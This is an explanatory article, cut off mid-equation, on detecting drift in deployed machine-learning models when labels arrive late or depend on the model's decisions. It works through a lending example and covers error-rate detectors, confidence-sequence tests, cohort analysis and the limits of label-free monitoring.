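# Monitoring deployed models for drift when labels arrive late or depend on the model's decisions

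## Why can a deployed model not simply be scored while it runs?

Model monitoring is the practice of checking whether a machine-learning model in daily use still predicts as well as it did when its builders tested it. Before deployment, the builders run the model on past cases they held back and count how often its predictions differ from the true outcomes, called labels. After deployment, people or software act on predictions about cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the errors can't be counted until the labels arrive. Labels arrive within minutes for a model that predicts whether a visitor will click on an advert, but they may take months for one that predicts fraud or unpaid debt, and some cases never get a label.

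Meanwhile, the model can get worse as customers, prices, laws and the software that feeds it data change. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) describes such failures as silent because the system makes wrong decisions without crashing or logging errors.

### A lender and its missing labels

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within 12 months, based on inputs such as income, employment and existing debts. The lender declines everyone above a cutoff and lends to the rest, using the same probability to set how much each may borrow. The label is whether the borrower defaulted within the 12 months. The lender wants to know this month how well the model is performing, but three separate problems make that hard to measure.

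A deployed model's labels often arrive long after its predictions. If a lender predicts whether a loan will default within a year, a default can come to light in the third month, but the lender cannot record "did not default" for a January loan until the following January. This label delay, called verification latency in research on data streams, leaves a blind period of recent predictions without a complete set of labels. The delay is shorter for fraud, where labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), but this is still too long for the standard detectors that track a model's errors to work in their original form. Tan (2025) notes in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that much drift research assumes labels arrive immediately after the prediction.

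Declined applicants never get a label, because someone who didn't receive the loan can neither repay it nor default on it. Labels that exist only for cases that received a certain decision are called selective labels.

For some borrowers, the lender's decision changes the label. Suppose the model gives an applicant a high probability of default, just under the cutoff, and the lender approves the applicant with a low credit limit. The borrower has less to repay and does not default. The prediction then looks wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened at the full limit. This effect of predictions on the outcomes they are meant to predict is called performativity.

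These problems also occur outside lending. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, with four of the sessions in banking or financial technology. In three sessions, participants described interventions that hide the outcomes they need. For example, early treatment of at-risk patients can prevent the readmissions that a model predicted. Teams in two sessions keep a small group of cases whose predictions nobody acts on, so that they can still observe the natural outcome. Teams in two other sessions could not withhold action because of regulation or business risk. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) groups these problems together as labels that are "delayed, missing, selectively observed, or changed by corrective action". Of the 94 sources it reviews, 15 report the problem and eight address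 some part of it.

### What a score would consist of

A monitor usually compares reference data with a production window. The reference data are labelled cases from a period when the model's performance was known and acceptable, such as the lender's loans from two years ago. The production window is a batch of recent cases, usually without labels, such as last month's applications.

Four performance measures come up repeatedly: accuracy, precision, recall and calibration. For the first three, an applicant counts as a predicted default if the model's probability of default is above the lender's cutoff. Accuracy is the share of all applicants for whom the prediction matches the outcome. It can be misleadingly high when the event is rare. If 5% of applicants default, a model that never predicts default is 95% accurate. Precision is the share of predicted defaulters who would default, and recall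 is the share of actual defaulters whom the model correctly identifies. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match the rates at which applicants default. Among applicants to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% probability, one in ten defaults.

The lender cannot compute precision, recall or overall accuracy from its own records, even after the 12-month wait, because it declined everyone it predicted would default and so never learns whether they would have repaid. It can still compute the default rate among the applicants it approved.

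### How the data can change

Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two parts:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

$P(X)$ describes who applies, and $P(Y\mid X)$ describes how likely each kind of applicant is to default. Suppose the lender has only two kinds of applicant. Salaried workers make up 80% and default at 4%; self-employed people make up 20% and default at 10%. The overall default rate is then 5.2%, and a well-trained model has learned both groups' default rates.

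Under *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays put. An advertising campaign brings in more self-employed applicants until they make up half. The overall default rate rises to 7%, yet the model's two probabilities are as correct as before. (Its accuracy may still slip a little, since more applicants now come from the group whose outcomes are harder to call.)

*Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, employers start to lay people off, and salaried workers now default at 8%. The mix of applicants and their application forms look the same as before, so the model still predicts 4% for salaried workers.

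*Label shift* is easier to describe if we split the joint distribution the other way, as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$. Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ does not, so the default rate moves while the mix of applicants within defaulters and within repayers stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the overall default rate to 10.4% in this way. By Bayes' rule, the default rate becomes 8.1% for salaried workers and 19.0% for the self-employed, and the self-employed share of applicants rises from 20% to 21%. Label shift therefore changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, and the categories overlap. Label shift is distinctive because it multiplies the odds of default by the same factor for every kind of applicant.

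Definitions of these terms vary. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three categories for clinical models, with a changed patient population, seasonal flu and new treatment guidelines as examples. It reserves "concept drift" for cases where $P(X)$ stays the same, while others apply the term to any change in the data. Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs, which can be observed without labels.

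Whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse are different questions, and Dolin and colleagues give each its own statistical test. For the second they set a tolerance $\tau$ and ask whether

$$M_{\text{reference}} - M_{\text{production}} > \tau$$

where $M$ is a performance measure such as accuracy. A harmful shift is one that pushes the model's error past the tolerance. The two questions can have different answers in both directions: Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, stress that some shifts do no harm and some failures produce no detectable shift. They give the case of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alert fires. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale that has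 really changed how younger users behave, or a broken data feed. The alert looks the same in all three cases, and the right response is different in each.

### Four substitutes for a score

Without timely labels, a team has to watch a proxy metric, a quantity it can measure now and believes changes with performance. Proxy metrics fall into four kinds.

| Substitute | What the lender would compute | What it needs |
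|---|---|---|
| Input comparison | How far this month's applicants differ from those in the reference data | Inputs from both periods, and no labels |
| Performance estimate | The accuracy to expect, judging by the model's own probabilities | Probabilities that are still calibrated for the new applicants |
| Second model | Where another model expects errors, or how often models disagree | Labelled reference data to train on, and errors that still follow the patterns found there |
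| Early or partial outcome | Missed payments in the first three months, or full outcomes for a small sample | Some real outcomes from after deployment, and a stable link between them and the 12-month label |

Each substitute can fail when the need listed in the right-hand column isn't met. Comparing inputs would catch the lender's advertising campaign but miss the layoffs. A performance estimate would also miss the layoffs and would continue to indicate good performance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this weakness in confidence-based performance estimation, a widely used open-source method that typically overestimates performance once $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use a second model in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their algorithm, D3M, raises an alarm based on disagreement between predictive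 models, and they designed it not to raise one for harmless shifts. Of the four substitutes, only early outcomes provide new information about $Y$, and the lender has to wait at least a few months for them.

### What teams monitor in practice

Most teams seem to watch inputs and outputs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 formal publications and 36 works of gray literature, such as blogs and white papers. Among properties of the data, these works monitored changes in the inputs most often (26% in the gray literature, 18% in the formal). Works that tracked performance mostly compared predictions with labels. Without labels, they used confidence scores, an auxiliary model run alongside the main model, or a model trained to predict errors. Only 3.3% named scarce labels as a problem they set out to solve.

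Naveed and colleagues wrote a second review in 2026, limited to monitoring that practitioners had built or used for production systems. In its 94 sources, the properties monitored most often were operational performance (speed, errors, cost), input drift, safety, and prediction drift. Concept drift came last of the 15 properties they coded. Two sources describe monitoring it, one of them in a research prototype.

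That figure needs some care, because concept drift ranked second among the aspects of model behaviour in the 2025 review, behind only performance. The two reviews differ partly because the 2026 review leaves out methods with no tie to practice, and 50 of its 94 sources cover generative AI. They probably also count differently. The 2025 review lists statistical comparisons of data distributions among the techniques for concept drift, but a comparison that uses no labels cannot establish that $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. The 2026 review also codes predictive performance separately, and finds a good deal of it. A team that scores its model against labels will eventually see the damage from concept drift, so the number of teams that would notice it is surely higher than is suggested by the two of 94 sources that address it by name.

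There is little evidence that any of this monitoring works. The 2026 review includes 78 sources that present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 report an evaluation in live production.

Practitioners' accounts in focus groups fit the reviews fairly well. In six of the seven groups that Leest and colleagues ran, teams tracked statistics of the model's predictions, such as the share of cases marked positive. In three, some teams tracked accuracy when feedback was available. A participant in one session said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool". A team in the same session expects a positive rate of around 5% and would read a jump to 20% as a sign that something is wrong with either the population or the model. This alarm is useful, but it doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

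Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, of whom 77% said they monitor their production systems and 23% said they do not. They also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models go unmonitored. The two results are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts models. The 91 practitioners complained surprisingly little about labels. About a third of them answered an open question about the difficulties of monitoring, and only 8% of the difficulties they raised concerned data quality and availability, the theme that includes missing labels. Teams that monitor inputs and response times may rarely need labels.

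Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure matches a count in the 2024 preprint *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, for which Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices from 1995 to 2023. They found that 62 of them, or 9.0%, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". The journal version appeared the same year under the title *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*.

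That finding is narrower than the claim people repeat. A manufacturer's public summary can leave out its surveillance plan, so the true share with some plan may well be higher, but a study after release is not necessarily continuous monitoring. It is more telling to compare the share with the 70.4% of the same documents that contained a performance study from before approval. The count is also becoming outdated, since by August 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,357 such devices, about twice as many as Muralidharan and colleagues examined. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a study in which researchers found only three that anyone had tested, before clearance, for whether they improve patients' health.

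## How much warning is lost when labels arrive late?

Statisticians have had good methods for detecting a rise in an error rate since the 1950s, but these methods need labels. They take a sequence $e_1, e_2, \dots$, where $e_t$ is 1 if the prediction for case $t$ was wrong and 0 if it was right, and raise an alarm when 1s become too frequent. The lender can apply them to the loans it approved. It expected all of those borrowers to repay, so every default is an error and the error rate is the default rate. Suppose this rate has been 5% for years and now rises to 8%.

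### Four detectors that watch errors

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up errors in excess of an allowance $k$ and never lets the total fall below zero. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, an experimental survey of detectors, give this rule:

$$g_0 = 0, \qquad g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } g_t > h$$

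The lender would set $k$ between the default rate it accepts and the rate it fears, say 0.065. Each default then adds 0.935 to the total and each repaid loan subtracts 0.065. At a 5% default rate the total loses 0.015 per loan on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 8% it gains 0.015 per loan, or 3 for every 200 loans. With the threshold $h$ at 5, an alarm requires at least six defaults in fairly quick succession. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones.

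CUSUM requires the lender to know its normal default rate. The Page-Hinkley test instead subtracts the average error so far, plus a small allowance, from each new error, and raises an alarm when the running sum of these differences climbs too far above its lowest point. But a slow rise in defaults also raises the average, which makes the rise harder to detect.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate $p_t$ over all labels since its last reset, and its standard deviation $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$. It stores their values from when their sum was lowest as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It issues a warning when $p_t + s_t$ exceeds $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, and an alarm when it exceeds $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. Because $p_t$ averages over all labels since the reset, DDM reacts slowly after a long stable period.

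ADWIN (adaptive windowing), described in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), keeps a window of recent errors and compares the average of its older part with the average of its newer part. When the two differ by more than chance would explain, the algorithm drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so users don't have to guess beforehand how fast the data will change. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

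### A test the lender can check every month

A threshold of two or three standard errors suits a single look at the data, but a lender who looks every month risks another false alarm each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show this with simulated zeros and ones whose true mean is 0.6. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that rate when they checked each sequence once. When they recomputed the bound as values came in and counted a failure at any point so far, the failure rate soon passed 10%. Splitting the 10% among all the planned checks restores the guarantee but loosens the bound, so real changes take longer to detect.

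Their own test has three steps, for a chosen false alarm rate $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\tau$:

1. From the reference data, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the model's normal error rate, with at most an $\alpha/2$ chance that the true rate is higher.
2. As labels arrive, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the error rate since deployment. The formula for $L_t$ guarantees that the chance of *any* bound in the whole sequence exceeding the true rate is at most $\alpha/2$. Statisticians call such a sequence of bounds a confidence sequence.
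3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \tau$.

A false alarm can happen only if $U$ is too low or some $L_t$ is too high. The probabilities of these two errors add up to at most $\alpha$, no matter how often or how long the lender checks. The test works for any bounded loss and makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It also ignores harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10%, and fed it corrupted images in batches of 50. Of the corruptions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to people.

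The guarantee has a price, and part of it falls on the reference data. The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, is

$$U = \bar{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the error rate among $n$ reference cases. With 1,000 reference loans, a 5% default rate and $\alpha$ at 5%, $U$ comes to 9.3%. A true default rate of 8% would never trigger the alarm, no matter how many loans matured. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore prefer bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors. In their simulation, these left a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 reference cases, and the margin should be smaller still for an outcome as rare as default.

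When the data drift, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a monitor that has run for a long time is also slower to detect a recent rise. A lender with a tolerance of one point and 4,800 matured loans from two years at a 5% error rate would need another 2,400 loans at 8%, a full year's worth, before the average reached 6%. The lender could instead start a fresh test at every time step and act on the first alarm from any of them, but this changes the guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\alpha$ steps, which is only 20 steps if $\alpha$ is 5%. To guarantee an average of ten years between false alarms with a new test for every loan, the lender would have to set $\alpha$ near 1 in 24,000 and wait for stronger evidence.

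Later work builds on this test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another detector to the same problem, and its expected detection delay is shorter when the error rises more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is still acceptable. The Python library MAPIE implements the original test, which needs at least some labels according to the library's documentation. For teams with few labels, the documentation cites *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the true errors with a second model's estimates of them.

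### What a 12-month wait costs

Suppose the lender grants 200 loans a month, and loans granted from today on default at 8% instead of 5%. Among 400 loans, the standard error of a 5% default rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.0109$$

A rise of three points is therefore about 2.75 standard errors, or 32 defaults instead of the expected 20. The lender takes two months to grant 400 loans, but the last of them matures a year later, so the alarm comes near the end of month 14. By then, the lender has granted 2,800 loans under the new conditions. About 224 of those borrowers will default, compared with 140 at the old rate.

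Month 14 is a typical date for the alarm, but chance can delay it. If the lender acts at two standard errors, the chance of an alarm by then is about 75%. The calculation treats the old 5% as exact and assumes the lender checks only once, so a test with the guarantee above would usually take longer.

The delay matters most when the damage is large. A small rise, from 5% to 6%, would take about 3,600 matured loans to detect with the same confidence, and the alarm would come around month 30. Of those 30 months, 12 are label delay and 18 are the time it takes to grant enough loans, which faster labels would not shorten.

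A late alarm also leaves little data for repairing the model. *Structuring the Processing Frameworks for Data Stream Evaluation and Application* (Komorniczak, Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski, 2024) points out that a detector fed with delayed labels reflects a past state of the data, and that a model retrained after its alarm learns from equally old cases. In month 14, the lender can learn about the new conditions only from the 400 loans from the first two months. If it replaces the model, the labels that arrive over the following year will still be outcomes of the old model's decisions.

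### Defaults arrive before repayments

A lender that scores loans as soon as their outcomes are known can greatly overestimate the default rate, because defaults become known before repayments do. After six months, a group of 200 loans may have produced five defaults and no confirmed repayments, so its default rate among resolved loans is 100%.

Mixing in older loans reduces this bias but does not remove it. The table below assumes a true default rate of 5%, with defaults spread evenly over the 12 months.

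| Loans included | Default rate among resolved loans | Default rate if unresolved loans count as repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months | 100% | 2.5% |
| Last 13 months | 26.9% | 2.7% |
| Last 18 months | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Last 24 months | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Even with two years of loans, the error in the middle column is nearly as large as the deterioration the lender wants to detect. The obvious correction, treating every loan without a default as good, produces an error in the opposite direction (right-hand column).

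Feeding each label to a detector as it arrives is safe while lending stays constant, but it can raise false alarms when lending grows. At 200 loans a month, 10 defaults and 190 repayments arrive each month, which gives the correct default rate of 5%. If the lender doubles its lending to 400 loans a month, defaults soon arrive from the larger groups of new loans, while repayments still come from the smaller groups of the year before. After 12 months the lender sees 20 defaults and 190 repayments in a month, an apparent default rate of 9.5%, though no borrower has become riskier. The confidence-sequence test would raise an alarm too. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive in delayed batches, but their guarantee doesn't cover labels whose delay depends on the outcome. Fraud labels are distorted further because they also depend on which alerts investigators choose to open.

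The simplest remedy is to compare loans at the same age, which lenders call cohort or vintage analysis. They group loans by the month they were granted and count defaults at a fixed age, such as six months, for every group. For example, they compare January's loans at six months with last January's at the same age. Unresolved loans no longer distort the result because both groups have the same share of them. However, a six-month default rate misses any change that affects only the later months.

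Survival analysis uses the loans of every age. For each month of age $a$, the lender divides the number of loans that defaulted at that age, $d_a$, by the number still open and under observation when they reached it, $n_a$. It then combines the monthly rates:

$$\text{12-month default rate} = 1 - \prod_{a=1}^{12}\left(1 - \frac{d_a}{n_a}\right)$$

This is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A loan granted four months ago contributes only to the first four monthly rates, so immature loans don't bias the estimate as long as conditions hold steady. After a change, the estimate mixes the early months of new loans with the late months of old ones, so it understates the damage. A lender that wants a quick alarm should compare recent monthly rates directly with the reference rates.

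The gain in speed can be large. In the example, the evidence needed is about 32 defaults where the lender expected 20, and the methods differ in how soon they collect it:

| What the lender compares | When the evidence is in |
|---|---|
| Fully matured loans | Month 14 |
| Each month's loans at six months of age | Month 10 |
| Monthly default rates of all loans granted since the change | Month 7 |
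| Monthly default rates of all open loans, if the change hits old and new borrowers alike | Month 2 |

The last row fits the layoffs, which would raise defaults among existing borrowers immediately. It doesn't fit a decline in the quality of new applicants. The row above it requires the lender to know when the change began, or to try several dates and accept more false alarms. Both rows also assume that the timing of defaults stays the same. If a recession makes the same borrowers default sooner, the early rates rise although the 12-month rate does not. (Missed payments could give an even earlier signal, but they are a stand-in for default.)

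Advertisers face a similar problem, because a customer may buy something days or weeks after clicking on an advert. A click without a purchase could mean that the customer will never buy or hasn't bought yet. Delayed-feedback models handle this by estimating two things together: the probability $p(x)$ that a customer with features $x$ ever buys, and how long buyers take. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda(x)$, the probability of seeing no purchase after time $s$ is

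$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)s}$$

The first part, $1 - p(x)$, covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Fitting the model to both purchases, with their delays, and clicks that haven't yet led to a purchase avoids treating every recent click as a failure. If loan defaults are spread evenly over time, the same reasoning gives a borrower who is up to date after six months a 2.6% chance of defaulting later, down from 5% at the start. These models were built to train predictors on fresh data. They are riskier for monitoring because a change in how quickly people buy looks much like a change in how many will buy until enough time has passed.

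### How the detectors do in experiments

Alencar and colleagues compared 16 detector configurations on seven kinds of synthetic data. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four changes, at cases 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. The model was a decision tree that learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. In one experiment they delayed every label, by up to 10,000 cases, and in another they permanently removed 95% to 99% of the labels. They repeated each setting 30 times.

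When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, most detectors still found the changes on most streams. On the MIXED stream, ADWIN typically raised exactly four alarms, each about 10,032 cases after the change. The delay accounted for 10,000 of those cases, so ADWIN needed only about 32 labelled cases to detect each change. It did less well on other streams, finding two of the four changes on one and typically none on another. In a simpler demonstration from the same survey, a model that was reset when ADWIN raised an alarm averaged 81.1% accuracy with immediate labels and 66.3% with delayed ones.

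A detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test found all four changes on every stream, with hardly any delay, because it raised between about 1,500 and 2,600 alarms per stream. Detecting every change is therefore not enough to show that a detector works well, and any evaluation that counts only detections would rank this one first.

The results with 99% of labels missing are probably a poor guide to how often these detectors raise false alarms. Alencar and colleagues conclude that DDM has a high false alarm rate in this setting because it raised about 380 alarms on MIXED. But only about 1,000 of the stream's 100,000 cases have labels, and DDM waits for 30 labels after each reset, so it could raise at most about 33 separate alarms. Labels are about 100 cases apart, so if the software counted each alarm again at every case until the next label arrived, four correct alarms would produce a total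 near 400. Most of the other detectors have totals close to this on the same stream. DDM's average delay of 14 cases is also implausibly short when labels are that far apart.

Late labels also make it harder to score models that keep learning. Evaluators usually store a model's first prediction and score it when the label arrives, by which time the model may have changed a great deal. Alencar and colleagues describe an alternative called continuous re-evaluation, in which the current model makes new predictions for cases still waiting for labels. An evaluator might request a new prediction for each waiting case after every 100 new labels, store them all, and later score them according to how much of the wait had passed. For a model of flight delays, this would show whether the forecast becomes accurate soon after take-off or only shortly before landing. Continuous re-evaluation doesn't produce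 labels any sooner, and it is of little use to the lender, who decides using the first prediction and whose model returns the same answer each time unless somebody updates it.

Some researchers try to keep the model learning before labels arrive. *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods that train on the model's own predictions, then undo or correct the update if the true label turns out to be different. The paper's new method reuses data from regions where the average input has not moved, and it improves accuracy by 0.59% to 2.29%, depending on the base model. Because it uses only inputs to identify stable regions, it would classify the lender's salaried applicants as stable throughout the layoffs.

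### A month of drift with labels a year away

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. They used a survey of mental health among technology workers to train a model that predicts whether a person had sought treatment, and to build a causal simulator that generates artificial respondents. Over 20 steps, they gradually halved the strength of the link between reporting that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment. People in this scenario still have the same problems but become less likely to seek treatment for them.

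Each step had 500 cases. At 300 cases a day, a step lasts about 1.7 days and the whole change takes about a month. The monitor raised an alarm when precision fell more than five points below its starting value of 0.78.

| Label delay | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | None within the 20 steps |
| One year | None within the 20 steps |

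The two alarms are missing partly because the simulation ends before they would have come. A month's delay is 18 steps, so the alarm from step 6 would have come at step 24, after the change was complete, and with a year's delay at about step 225. The alarm rule is also rather noisy. The model makes about 280 positive predictions per step, so a five-point drop between two steps is only about one and a half standard errors. With immediate labels, the alarm stopped at step 7 and returned for good at step 10.

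Precision fell as low as 0.64 and ended at 0.69, and none of the three monitors that Lafrance and colleagues tried without labels gave useful warning. The error from compressing the inputs and reconstructing them never crossed its threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, found no change in the three inputs that mattered most to the model. The third monitor was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The largest divergence among the 22 inputs crossed its threshold in 14 of 21 steps, but the crossings had no relation to the size of the change, so a team that received those alerts would probably have learned to ignore them.

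The researchers designed the simulation to keep the inputs unchanged, so it cannot show how often real changes go unseen for that reason. They propose running such simulations before deployment to find out which relationships a model depends on. In this simulation, precision fell below their limit of 0.70 once the link had weakened by about a third (95% interval 21% to 44%). Of the five inputs the model relied on most, this was the only one that took precision below the limit when its link was weakened. A team that knew this could collect labels faster for people who report that their mental health interferes with their work.

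## What can unlabelled data show, and what can it never show?

The three label-free monitors in the mental-health simulation gave no useful warning of a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that did not change the inputs. No other monitor could have detected it from the same data, because a monitor without labels uses only the inputs, the model's outputs and old reference data, and a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ need not affect any of them.

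### Two worlds with the same applications

Suppose the lender approves 1,000 salaried applicants this month. In the reference data, borrowers like these defaulted at a rate of 4%. In one possible world they still do. In another, employers are about to lay people off and 12% will default. The applications look the same in both worlds, with the same mix of incomes, debts and jobs. No monitor can tell the two worlds apart without labels, for the following reasons:

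1. The model is a fixed function of the application, so the same applications produce the same predicted probabilities.
2. Anything the monitor computes, whether an average, a distance between two distributions or the output of a second model, depends only on the applications, the probabilities and the reference data. All of these are the same in both worlds.
3. The monitor is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either world.
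4. An alarm in the 4% world is a false alarm. If the lender limits false alarms to 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the 12% world.

Having 120 defaults instead of 40, and 88% accuracy instead of 96%, would matter a great deal to the lender. More applications wouldn't help the lender tell which world it is in, because they would come from the same distribution in both.

The argument applies only if the inputs keep the same *joint* distribution. Suppose the share of self-employed applicants and the share with large debts both stay the same, but the large debts are now concentrated among the self-employed. A monitor that checks one input at a time would find nothing, while one that checks combinations could find the change. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts the limit in terms of how far the joint distribution has moved:

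$$P(\text{alarm after a change}) - P(\text{alarm without a change}) \le \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the input distribution has not changed, $\delta$ is zero and the monitor does no better than chance.

Sanderink tested this with a rule that pools a predicted error for each case into one warning score. On 10,000 images, the rule scored 0.955 when the images had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but exactly 0.500 when Sanderink changed only the labels. A test on historical share prices is more informative, because nobody injected the drift. The pooled scores reached only about 0.55 at identifying days when a model ranked shares badly, while an index built from the returns that followed earlier rankings reached 0.72.

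### What the theorems add

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled reference distribution and of the production inputs, a method can find the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if that knowledge and the method's assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $P(Y\mid X)$.

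If only one $P(Y\mid X)$ is possible, averaging the model's expected error over the production inputs gives its error rate. If two are possible, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier whose accuracy nobody could determine. In the lender's case, this classifier predicts repayment wherever the first $P(Y\mid X)$ gives a higher probability of default than the second, and default wherever it gives a lower one. The classifier makes more errors under the first than under the second, but the available data are the same under both.

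For a particular classifier the task can be easier. The lender's accuracy on approved borrowers depends only on their average default rate, not on which of them default. The lender can't work out that average from the applications either, but it could assume a limit on how far the rate has moved. If it is confident that the default rate of its salaried borrowers has moved by no more than three points, its accuracy on them is between 93% and 99%. It would have to base the three-point limit on something other than the applications.

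Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, reach the same boundary by treating the date $T$ as another variable. The inputs have drifted if $X$ depends on $T$. Concept drift, which they call real drift, has occurred if $Y$ depends on $T$ even among cases with the same inputs:

$$Y \not\perp T \mid X$$

Dated applications are enough to test whether the inputs $X$ depend on time $T$, and some detectors can do this for any distribution, given enough data. Testing for concept drift requires the labels $Y$. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of unsupervised drift detection, therefore treats changes in the inputs as the only kind of drift that matters in that setting.

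Hinder and colleagues show that no detector of concept drift works for every distribution, even with labels. Two applicants rarely have identical inputs, so comparing applicants across dates requires an assumption about which ones are similar enough to compare.

The error rate is also an imperfect guide to concept drift. Suppose the default rate rises from 4% to 5% among the lender's salaried applicants, 80% of the total, and falls from 10% to 6% among the self-employed. The overall rate stays at 5.2%, although both of the model's probabilities are now wrong. Conversely, the advertising campaign raised the overall rate without any concept drift. Oda (2026) concludes in *What Changed?* that detectors that track errors, such as ADWIN and DDM, report every alarm as concept drift, while those that compare inputs can report only a change in inputs.

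### When the inputs move as well

In practice, label-free monitors catch some concept drift, because the events that change $P(Y\mid X)$ often change $P(X)$ too. Layoffs severe enough to triple the default rate would probably also bring in applicants with shorter job histories and larger loan requests. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time to Retrain?* that label-free detectors of concept drift rely on these changes happening together, which is not guaranteed.

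Unlabelled data can help locate concept drift that coincides with a change in the inputs. Hinder and colleagues tested this on data streams in which concept drift occurred once, at the same moment as an input change. ShapeDD, a detector that uses no labels, raised an alarm at that point in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset, and raised few alarms where nothing had changed. It also responded to between half and nine-tenths of the segments counted as changes in the inputs alone. They suggest using such a detector to find candidate dates and then applying a separate test for concept drift. The lender would have to wait for labels before running that second test.

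In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) tried to get closer to $P(Y\mid X)$ without labels by tracking the share of cases near the model's decision boundary, where changes are more likely to affect predictions. This can reduce false alarms from irrelevant changes elsewhere. But the share depends only on the inputs and the model, so it would be the same in the lender's 4% and 12% worlds.

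### What an assumption buys

With the right assumption, unlabelled data can yield a number. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, which is label shift. (A clinic suits the method better than the lender does, because the method needs the model's recall, which the lender can't compute.)

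Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia (its recall) and 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). When 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of everyone:

$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.17$$

A few months later it flags 24%. Under label shift the recall and false positive rate stay the same, because the X-rays within each group look as they did before. The only unknown is the new base rate $\pi$:

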